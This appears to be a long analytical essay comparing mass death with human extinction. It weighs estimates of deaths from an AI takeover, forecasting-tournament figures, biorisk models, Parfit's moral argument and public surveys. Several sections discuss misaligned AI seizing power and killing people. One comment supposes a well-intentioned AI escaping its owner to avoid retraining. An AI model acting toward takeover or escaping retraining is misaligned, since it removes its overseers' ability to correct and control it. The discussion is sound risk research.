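The AI might also want to kill or alter people. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on goals less specific than the condition of the people now alive. The takeover could also kill people if mass death helped the AI win or keep power.

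| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Chance that it kills a large share | Share of people killed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% | About 30% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% | Not given |
| The takeover itself | 5% | Not given | About 25% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. Adding them slightly overstates the total, because more than one cause could apply in the same future. If they were independent, the chance that at least one of them killed everyone would be

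1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) = 22.5 percent.

The rounding makes little difference to figures this rough. He then estimates that about 35 percent of people die in the 75 percent of cases without extinction, so expected deaths are

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) = 51 percent,

or about half of everyone alive. This is an average over very different futures. It doesn't mean that he expects about 4 billion people to die and 4 billion to live.

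A simpler calculation gives the same answer and makes the inputs easier to test. Greenblatt's figures imply that an AI's wish to kill would kill about 7 percent of people on average. If the causes are independent, one person's chance of surviving all three is 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.93, or 49 percent. The next table shows the results of changing one guess at a time. The results for different chances of slight concern assume that everyone dies if that concern is missing or insufficient.

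| Change to Greenblatt's guesses | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| The takeover itself kills nobody | 35% |
| A wish to kill does twice as much harm | 55% |
| The takeover itself kills twice as many people | 67% |
| The chance of slight concern is 50%, not 85% | 70% |
| The chance of slight concern is 12.5%, not 85% | 93% |

Every input is a guess, but the chance of slight concern affects the result most. It is also the guess that depends on aliens and acausal trade. In a reply to a reader, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would itself be kind enough to want people alive at roughly 50 percent, then revised it to somewhat more. Someone who accepts about 50 percent but thinks the trades are fanciful would expect about 70 percent of people to die.

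Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity, so his 25 percent estimate is a compromise between very different possibilities. By contrast, even a large mistake about whether the AI would want to kill people would hardly change the total.

Such guesses can also shift quickly. A participant in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people. When asked to explain the figure, they said it felt more like a third that day, and they later lowered it to about 20 percent.

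### Estimates that are much higher

One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepts the structure of his argument but sees no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would have any reason to keep people alive. The reader gives about 1 percent to an AI caring about people because of its training, 1 percent to trade with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5 to 10 percent to trade with aliens. The 93 percent in the table above comes from the middle of the reader's range.

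The reader's best argument is that a takeover would be evidence that developers' methods had failed badly. If developers could make an AI care about people in a lasting way, they could probably also have prevented it from taking over. This is a good reason to lower Greenblatt's 85 percent, but probably not all the way to 12.5 percent, because developers might give an AI some concern for people and still fail to make it obey them.

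Another commenter on the notes calculates that about 89 percent of people would die after a takeover. The commenter expects either very few deaths or nearly total ones, for two reasons. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths soar. The commenter compares this with fatal air crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board and few of which kill a middling share. The commenter also warns that AIs may behave irrationally, so they might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed the AIs themselves.

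The argument about resistance is weaker than it looks, because people can't threaten an AI that already has effectively all power, and it could move them into shelters by force. The comparison with air crashes is also doubtful, because an AI in full control could choose how many people to spare, while nobody chooses how many passengers die in a crash. Past epidemics have often killed a middling share of a population.

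The 89 percent also depends on what counts as a takeover. The commenter gives a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or keeps only a tiny fraction of people in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. If the second outcome kills half of humanity, expected deaths across all three outcomes are 33 percent of the population. Dividing that by the 37 percent chance of the first two outcomes gives 89 percent. So the commenter seems to treat every takeover as one that kills more than 1 percent of people. If takeovers in which hardly anyone died made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the figure would fall to about 70 percent.

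### Where the disagreement lies

The two sides agree that keeping people alive would take very few resources. Yudkowsky puts the share of the Sun's light needed at just under half a billionth, and Greenblatt puts it at a billionth at most. Yudkowsky also calculates that the bodies of 8 billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He concludes that our survival would depend on whether the AI cared about us, however large the solar system is.

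They disagree partly about what slight concern would look like. Greenblatt has in mind an AI that would give up a small share of whatever it has. If it would give up a millionth of its resources and keeping people alive takes a billionth, people survive, however much it has. But an AI might instead place a fixed value on people and compare that with the value of whatever else it could have. If it could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be one galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. Such an AI could prefer a world with people to the same world without them and still choose an extra galaxy over keeping people alive.

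Humans sometimes show the first kind of concern. Few people would wipe out a planet of intelligent aliens for its resources, even if they had ambitious plans for them. But humans aren't a reliable guide to AIs, and people have often taken land from weaker neighbours when they would have given up very little by leaving them alone. Neither side has yet identified an experiment that would settle the question. Today's AIs usually treat people well, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is little guide to what they would do with far more power. They are right that it doesn't prove lasting concern, but it is some evidence, and a theory that predicts complete indifference ought to explain it.

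### Why the answer may change few decisions

Greenblatt thinks this dispute should have little effect on what people do about AI. He says people probably shouldn't act very differently if they came to expect 90 percent of people to die after a takeover rather than 25 percent, or if they raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 10 to 90 percent. In all these cases humanity would lose control, and the long-term future would probably be much worse.

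Christiano agrees that a chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent. Soares cares most about what humanity could achieve in the universe over the very long term, and he expects a takeover to destroy that potential even if a few people survive in an alien zoo. The commenter who arrived at 89 percent also thinks the exact figure shouldn't matter to most people.

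But the figure may matter more to the public than to these writers. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If warnings of near-certain death are wrong, they could frighten people into supporting a cause for false reasons. The commenter compares this to a climate activist who claims that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denies that his warnings are misleading. He thinks most people would call every likely outcome of a takeover death.

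## What the published probabilities say

Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction assumes that an AI takeover has happened. Most other published figures don't, so they can't be compared directly with his. Researchers sometimes confuse what these estimates measure. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of any existential catastrophe by 2120, including one with survivors, at about one in six. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) misreports this as the chance of human extinction by 2100.

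### Reading a probability of extinction

Before using a probability of extinction, a reader needs to know what event it covers, by what date, how few survivors count as extinction, who gave the figure, and what they assumed.

The question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers combined extinction with permanent disempowerment and set no deadline, so the answers don't give a probability for extinction alone or by a particular date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer was 5 percent and that a few very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Among the audience of a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 percent. The gap shows how much the choice of respondents can matter, but not that either group was wrong, since the audience had chosen to attend, answered more than two years later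 and saw slightly different wording.

The probabilities also depend on how large a fall in population a question requires. In 2022, a question about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus covered any fall of more than 95 percent, which could leave almost 400 million people alive. Somebody could, without contradiction, give that outcome a 2 percent chance and think it almost impossible for fewer than 5,000 people to survive.

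Sienicki and Sienicki point out that avoiding extinction for a fixed period is different from avoiding it for good. A low probability of extinction by 2030 is therefore weak evidence about the probability by 2100.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the best-known attempt to ask about mass death and extinction separately. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions). They made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, tried to persuade one another and revised their figures.

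The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. It kept questions about whether engineered pathogens would cause either outcome out of the team discussions because it feared that participants might produce dangerous information. It asked them only in surveys before and after the tournament.

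The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. The last column divides the extinction median by the catastrophe median.

| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | About 1% |

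The AI experts gave a 12 percent chance of catastrophe and a 3 percent chance of extinction, so about three quarters of the catastrophic risk they saw was of catastrophes short of extinction. The superforecasters thought a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen would almost never end in extinction.

These ratios are only a rough guide, because the forecaster with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and the chance of extinction at 1 percent, a second puts them at 10 and 0.1 percent, and a third at 20 and 10 percent. The medians are 10 and 1 percent, which suggests that one catastrophe in ten ends in extinction, but two of the three forecasters think half of them do. Taking the median of each forecaster's ratio is better because it keeps each person's two answers together.

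The biorisk experts' figures need particular caution. Only seven of them answered the final survey, and Williams says the institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so these experts may worry more than most specialists. Their answers are also hard to reconcile. The median biorisk expert expected no biological attack to kill 100,000 people by 2050, but gave a 1 percent chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100. The later date could explain some of the discrepancy. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

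### Why the forecasters thought extinction was so hard

Rose Hadshar summarised the AI forecasts with the institute and collected the teams' written arguments. Perhaps the most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand, twice the threshold. Several forecasters added that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to hunt down people who couldn't threaten it.

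Others replied that an advanced AI might have technology nobody has thought of yet, or might make Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. The argument that remote people would survive is therefore much stronger for a disease that travellers have to carry than for an AI that controls the world's industry. The superforecasters' ratios fit this distinction, because the superforecasters thought a catastrophe was far more likely to end in extinction if AI caused it.

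Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so the institute also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. Hadshar reports that the fifth of the AI experts who did best at this task gave a median probability of 0.24 percent for extinction from AI, against 3 percent for all the AI experts. This is only weak evidence that better forecasters see less risk, because the top fifth was just five people and the task tested how well they predicted other people's forecasts rather than what AI will do.

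### How the forecasts have fared

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

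If the superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, it only partly follows that their extinction figures are far too low. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. So if the superforecasters were wrong only about the speed of AI progress, their own reasoning would put the risk at about 1 percent, still below the 2 percent the experts gave without that assumption.

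The remaining disagreement is largely about what advanced AI would do, which a mathematics competition doesn't test. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions with known outcomes. The institute also found no significant link between how accurate people's short-range forecasts were and their views on long-term risk, so these results are little help in deciding whose extinction figure to trust.

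### Newer surveys

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel about AI catastrophes that would kill more than 10 percent of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two levels of AI progress by 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
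| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. This estimate supports the claim that experts expect AI to cause a major disaster, but it gives almost no information about the risk of mass death on a global scale.

The institute's summary gives no estimate for extinction, so nobody can use it to update the tournament's 25 percent ratio. To compare AI risk with all global catastrophic risk, the institute used the better method of calculating each expert's ratio before taking the median. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributes about two thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI.

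In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a smaller study that the institute published in 2024, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

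That definition excludes a takeover after which billions of people live comfortably in a world they can't control. One reader thought it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes that reader expected from AI. The two groups disagreed less when they considered the next thousand years and included other bad outcomes, such as a large fall in population or well-being. Some of the original gap therefore came from the deadline and the definition.

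### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three methods

Some researchers have tried to calculate biological risk instead of asking people for their overall judgement. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used three methods and warned that all three were rough.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie began with an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. The survey asked directly about extinction, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought the answers were probably subjective and unreliable.

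Their second method started from a risk assessment of laboratory research on potentially pandemic pathogens. The assessment estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year that an accident in the United States would start a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. That gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year worldwide. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

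The third method used a power law, a curve on which the chance of an event falls by the same factor each time its size is multiplied by ten. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, they used

chance that an attack kills more than x people = x^(−0.5)

An attack that kills more than 1,000 people is then about 30 times less likely than one that kills a single person, and the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion is about 1 in 70,000. They assumed one attack a year and a 10 percent chance that an attack of that size would lead to extinction. For war, they used an exponent of −0.41 and assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of wars with more than 5 billion deaths, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction.

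| Method | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | Not given | About 1 in 50, by 2100 |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Power law for terrorism | 1 in 710,000 | 1 in 7,100 |
| Power law for war | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 |

The highest figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest. The power-law figures are also very sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent for terrorism were −0.6 instead of −0.5, the estimated risk would fall about ninefold. The deadliest biological attack in the paper's records killed an estimated 30,000 people, so the curve has to extend to a death toll more than 100,000 times larger. The curve may also mix injuries with deaths, since the paper's example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is Aum Shinrikyo's, which killed far fewer than 1,000 people.

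The 10 percent chance of extinction after 5 billion deaths looks high. In 2017 such an attack would have left about 2.5 billion people alive, and Rodriguez thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely after a pandemic that killed half of humanity. But the estimates could also be too low. They are based on past attacks, wars and research. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say the estimates leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that makes advanced biological weapons available to many more people.

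### Grilo's fit to past epidemics

Vasco Grilo (2024) started from deaths in epidemics. In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, he used records going back to 1500 to estimate the share of humanity that epidemics killed each year. He then fitted a Pareto distribution, a common form of power law, to the worst years:

chance that more than a share x of humanity dies in a year = (m/x)^α

The fit determines m and α. For extinction, x is 1, so the annual chance is m^α. Grilo repeated the calculation with different cut-offs, each time leaving out the years below the cut-off.

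| Smallest share of humanity killed in the years he included | Annual chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.202% | 1 in 4,900 |
| 1.31% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 7.30% (six years) | 1 in 1 million |
| 7.39% (three years) | 1 in 93,000 |
| 10.1% (two years) | Practically zero |

Using the worst three years instead of the worst six makes the estimated probability of extinction about 11 times as high, while using only the worst two makes it practically zero. Grilo thinks two years are far too few to rely on. He concludes that, judging only from the historical pattern, a pandemic could possibly cause human extinction.

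The higher results conflict with humanity's long survival, which suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century. A risk of 1 in 4,900 a year is about 2 percent per century. Grilo doesn't believe those results. In a reply to a reader, he guesses that the annual chance of extinction from a natural pandemic is below 1 in 10 billion, and says he meant only that a Pareto distribution was worth considering.

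Another reader fitted the same data with a curve that falls more steeply at the highest death tolls. It seemed to fit well and gave a much lower chance of extreme pandemics, because an ordinary power law predicts more of the worst pandemics than the records contain. Both curves can describe most past epidemics reasonably well and still give vastly different probabilities of extinction.

The data for the worst years are doubtful as well. Grilo assumed that historical records miss most deaths in early epidemics, so he multiplied the recorded deaths for the 1520s by about 15. His adjusted figures imply that epidemics in the Americas killed 22 percent of humanity between 1546 and 1548, although by most estimates well under a fifth of the world's people lived there even before Europeans arrived. All six of the worst years come from this period. A reader also points out that the peoples of the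 Americas had been cut off from a larger population that carried many human diseases new to them, which isn't true of the world's population today.

No curve fitted to these records can measure the danger from engineered pathogens, because the records contain no engineered pandemics.

### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* that high estimates of existential risk from biology lack the evidence such claims need. Ord's estimate, one of the best known, is about a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics cause an existential catastrophe over a century. Thorstad stresses that a pathogen would have to overcome many obstacles to kill nearly everyone, and that people have rarely wanted to do that. He thinks it is up to people who give high estimates to explain how such a catastrophe could happen, not up to sceptics to prove it impossible.

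The calculations above mostly support him. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's informal survey gives a result close to Ord's, but their other methods give figures hundreds or thousands of times lower. Ord's estimate covers more than extinction, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Specialists may avoid publishing their most worrying scenarios, so the lack of a detailed public scenario isn't proof of safety. The institute had a similar concern when it kept the questions on catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the team discussions, though the teams did discuss other biological risks. But readers can't examine unpublished evidence, so the possibility that it exists doesn't help them choose between 1 in 30 and 1 in 30,000.

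Millett and Snyder-Beattie give a better reply, which is that uncertainty about a very small risk usually raises the overall estimate. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that the chance of extinction is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is one in a thousand. Their overall estimate should be about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the figure they thought most likely. So a sceptic who relies on a very low estimate needs to be very confident in it.

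This reply doesn't justify Ord's figure. To reach 1 in 30 this way, someone would need to assign, for example, a one in three chance that the true risk is 10 percent, which would itself need evidence. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that even their lowest estimates, which are lower than Ord's, could justify spending more on prevention, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

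## How much the difference between mass death and extinction matters

How much weight those future generations deserve is a moral question. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) addressed this question by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

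With today's population, the war that leaves survivors would kill about 8.1 billion people, and killing everyone would add only 82 million deaths. Parfit's view depends on what could come later. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and he expected the Earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years, so nearly all of civilisation's possible history is still ahead.

Parfit thought two groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them, would regret the happy lives that never happened. The second group cares little about total happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would expect the greatest achievements to lie in the future. Parfit had special hopes for moral philosophy because he thought few people had studied it without religious assumptions until recently. In *What's The Worst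 That Could Happen?*, Coghlan finds that emphasis too narrow and adds literature, law, medicine and people's capacity to care for one another.

The comparison also depends on whether the survivors would recover. Let N be the number of people alive now, F the number of future lives that humanity could still have, and v the chance that the survivors recover. If failing to recover would lose the whole future, then:

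loss from peace to the 99 percent war = 0.99N + (1 − v)F

further loss from that war to extinction = 0.01N + vF

When F is enormous, the further loss is greater only if v is above about one half. If the survivors had a 30 percent chance of recovering, 70 percent of the expected loss of the future would already come from the war they survived. If an attacker stayed in power permanently, v might be close to zero. By Parfit's own reasoning, the attack would then be nearly as bad as extinction, even though 82 million people survived it.

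### Whether people who never exist lose anything

Many people think a catastrophe is bad because of what it does to people who exist. In its strictest form, this view holds that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On this view, extinction would be terrible because it would kill 8.2 billion people, but it would be only slightly worse than a war that killed 99 percent of them, because people who are never conceived can't lose anything. Some contractualists, who ask whether we could justify an act to each person it affects, reach a similar conclusion. They count the pain, deaths and despair of the last generation, but not the births that never happen.

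Parfit argued in a talk that the strict form can't be right. Suppose a government chooses a cheap policy that will kill many people in the distant future. The choice also affects who meets whom and which children they have, so the victims would never have existed under the more expensive policy. The cheap policy is therefore not worse for any of them, but Parfit thought it was clearly just as wrong as if it had been.

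This is a strong reason to care how future people live, but it doesn't show that their absence would be a loss. Someone can consistently think that we mustn't harm future people but have no duty to create them. A few philosophers, the antinatalists described in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025), go further and think it would be better for humanity to go extinct than to survive for a very long time.

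Extinction might also wrong people who are already dead. *Do we owe the past a future?* argues that many earlier people made great sacrifices for later generations, and that we wrong them if we squander those sacrifices, even though doing so makes their lives no worse. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has questioned the argument. If it works, it shows that extinction would be especially bad without requiring an estimate of how many people might live in the future. It would presumably also count against a permanent tyranny that destroyed what those earlier people had worked for.

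### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) conclude in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* that Parfit was right about what most people think. They first surveyed 183 Americans, 78 percent of whom said human extinction would be bad. They then asked other participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible.

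Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then compared the differences between the outcomes. Schubert and colleagues counted them as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they saw a greater difference between 80 percent of people dying and everyone dying than between nobody dying and 80 percent dying.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. One version replaced people with zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe. In a utopian version, any survivors recovered and humanity went on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

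| Version of the question | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

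The table shows the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. All the changes raised that share among the general public, although the effect of sterility in the American sample could have been due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect long-term consequences. They add that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so careful thought might lead more people to agree with Parfit.

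The second conclusion needs more evidence. A correlation with test scores doesn't show what people would believe after careful thought, and a reminder about the future directs attention towards one side of the argument. Even with that reminder, about half of the British participants and most of the Americans didn't find extinction uniquely bad. The plain version also left open whether the survivors would recover, while in the utopian version they would. Some participants may therefore have answered differently because they had new facts, not because their values had changed.

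Newer surveys suggest that people who think extinction would be bad don't necessarily make preventing it their top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66 to 70 percent of participants in three American and Chinese samples thought extinction within about a century would be bad, while 7 to 9 percent thought it would be good. When Americans ranked eight problems, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

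Participants gave preventing extinction low priority even though they thought extinction was a real possibility. In one sample, the median American gave it a 5 percent chance this century but thought the chance would have to be 30 percent before prevention became society's top priority. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower that threshold by first asking some people about a risk to a city of one million. The median threshold fell from 20 to 9.5 percent, but people gave preventing extinction no more priority over everyday problems. Training people for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply an event's probability by its consequences didn't change their priorities either. A government that justified its spending mainly by the value of future generations might therefore struggle to win public support.

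### If a few people kill everyone else

The choice between these moral views matters most when the survivors of an attack are the attackers themselves. YonatanK, who offered a $500 bounty in June 2025 for serious discussion of this case, asks what an ordinary person would lose if a few people used obedient AI to kill nearly everyone else. That person would lose their life, their children and almost everyone they know, just as they would in an extinction. But researchers who define existential risk by the fate of the species may not count the attack as an existential catastrophe, because the killers and their descendants would continue the species.

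YonatanK also argues that aligning AI to its users doesn't prevent such an attack, since the killers' AI would be doing what they wanted. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone, and that alignment research replaces it with a 5 percent chance that 10,000 people in control of an AI kill everybody else. Somebody who cares only that the species continues would consider this an enormous improvement, but almost everyone alive would still have a 5 percent chance of being killed. Real alignment research might lower both risks, but YonatanK is right that nobody can assume it does. He thinks people who invest in alignment without asking what users could do with an aligned AI may become complicit in genocide.

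Alexey Turchin replied that such a risk resembles ageing, which will also kill him, his friends and his relatives, and that the only difference is the value of future generations. YonatanK found this far too casual, because most people fear a massacre of everyone they love in a way they don't fear growing old. The comparison is also weak because people who age usually live for decades and leave children behind, while the attack would take most of those years from them and kill the children too.

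Turchin made a better argument from self-interest. If AI could end ageing, people alive now might live for billions of years, so they would have a personal stake in the distant future. YonatanK answered that anyone who pursues AI for this reason, without a plan to stop the AI's owners from killing everyone else, implicitly accepts that danger. Turchin hoped instead for a benevolent AI that cared about everybody, but he described this goal without a plan for reaching it.

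Another commenter, Seth Herd, agrees that people neglect this danger but doesn't call it an existential risk. He expects the victors to rebuild civilisation, probably quickly, and thinks their world would preserve many human values and contain more joy than suffering unless someone whose sadism lasted took control, which he calls "quite possible". He still considers the outcome a catastrophe and probably a large loss of humanity's potential. His optimism is doubtful, because people prepared to kill billions would be unusual, and their treatment of the victims is some evidence of how they would treat anyone else in their power. YonatanK objects to people with an unusual moral theory making such choices for everyone else, and fears that some might hide the danger most people face to win allies against extinction.

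Mitchell Porter replies that he doubts the heads of AI companies would want to exterminate humanity, just as he expects national leaders to disarm their rivals instead of killing them. He also expects any human ruler's advantage to be brief, because AI would soon become superintelligent and take over most of the decisions. In a separate discussion, YonatanK points out that the killers might need only AI well short of human level. With their rivals dead, they could stop before developing anything more dangerous. This is a good answer to Porter's claim that their advantage would be brief, but it doesn't address his doubts about motives.

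### Where the ranking flips

A calculation shows how much depends on counting future people. Suppose one disaster would kill 10 percent of humanity, or 820 million people, and has a 1 percent chance of happening this century. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion and has a 0.01 percent chance. These figures are close to the superforecasters' medians for engineered pathogens. Suppose too that humanity recovers fully from the 10 percent disaster. The expected loss from each is

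probability × (present deaths + future lives prevented)

Counting only people alive now, the 10 percent disaster is ten times worse. With F future lives, the two are equal when

0.01 × 820 million = 0.0001 × (8.2 billion + F)

which gives F = 73.8 billion. About 130 million babies are born each year, so it would take less than six centuries of births at that rate to reach this number. If humanity could expect a longer future, extinction would be the worse risk. Bostrom gives 10¹⁶ lives, or ten thousand trillion, as a conservative estimate of humanity's potential, in a passage that Schubert and colleagues quote.

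| What counts | Expected loss from the 10 percent disaster | Expected loss from extinction | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 8.2 million lives | 820,000 lives | The 10 percent disaster, 10 times |
| Also 73.8 billion future lives | 8.2 million | 8.2 million | Neither |
| Also 1 trillion future lives | 8.2 million | 101 million | Extinction, 12 times |
| Also 10¹⁶ future lives | 8.2 million | 1 trillion | Extinction, about 120,000 times |
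| The same, if the 10 percent disaster has a 2 percent chance of ending humanity's prospects | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | The 10 percent disaster, 2 times |

If there would be 10¹⁶ future lives, someone who gave each one about 1/135,000 of the weight of a present life would rank the two risks equally. So a person has to give future people's existence some weight to share Parfit's priorities, but doesn't have to value them as much as present people.

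The ranking reverses again in the last row of the table. If the 10 percent disaster is 100 times as likely as extinction, it would threaten the future more even if its chance of leading to permanent collapse or disempowerment were only a little over 1 percent. A natural pandemic that killed 10 percent of people probably wouldn't have that large a chance, but an attack that began a takeover easily might.

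Two other assumptions could change the result. The first is how likely each disaster is. If the 10 percent disaster were less than ten times as likely as extinction, extinction would be worse even counting only present lives. The biorisk experts' median estimates were 3 percent for a catastrophe and 1 percent for extinction, so on their figures preventing extinction comes first whether or not future lives count. The second assumption is how long humanity would otherwise last, which depends on other dangers. If the chance of extinction were one in six in every century, humanity would last about 550 more years on average. That is about 71 billion births at today's rate, slightly too few to change the ranking. Someone who is very pessimistic about every future century therefore has less reason to treat extinction as much worse than mass death than someone who thinks the danger will pass.

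### Which precautions depend on the answer

Most of the precautions governments are considering make sense whether or not extinction is much worse than mass death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should do much more even if future generations don't matter. Using Ord's estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They recommend better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and better ways of tracing an engineered pathogen to its maker.

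Their estimate is probably too high, because they assume each existential catastrophe from AI would kill at least 5 billion people, and a takeover might kill far fewer. But their conclusion could hold even if the estimate is far too high. A 1 percent risk to 340 million Americans means 3.4 million expected deaths. Reducing that risk by one hundredth, to 0.99 percent, would prevent 34,000 of them, which is worth $340 billion if the government will pay $10 million to prevent one death. If the true risk were a hundred times smaller, the same proportional reduction would still be worth $3.4 billion.

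*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly says that many methods of averting extinction are likely to help with other global catastrophes. In the debate over asymmetric risk, the most useful shared precautions would be preventing any small group from directing a powerful AI without oversight and training AI to refuse mass killing, whoever orders it. A commenter on YonatanK's post notes that even an AI trained this way to have good values might have to escape from a murderous owner to avoid being retrained, and would then look exactly like a misaligned AI.

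The case for refuges depends much more on one's moral view. Imagine a $1 billion shelter for 1,000 people that would have a 50 percent chance of preserving the species if everybody else died. With a 0.01 percent chance of such a disaster, the shelter would save 0.05 present lives on average, at a cost of $20 billion per life. If the survival of the species also led to 73.8 billion future lives, the cost would fall to about $270 per life. Shulman and Thornley call refuges a "pure longtermist" good, one that does little for people alive now but improves humanity's long-term prospects. They think governments should fund such goods only as far as present citizens are willing to pay.

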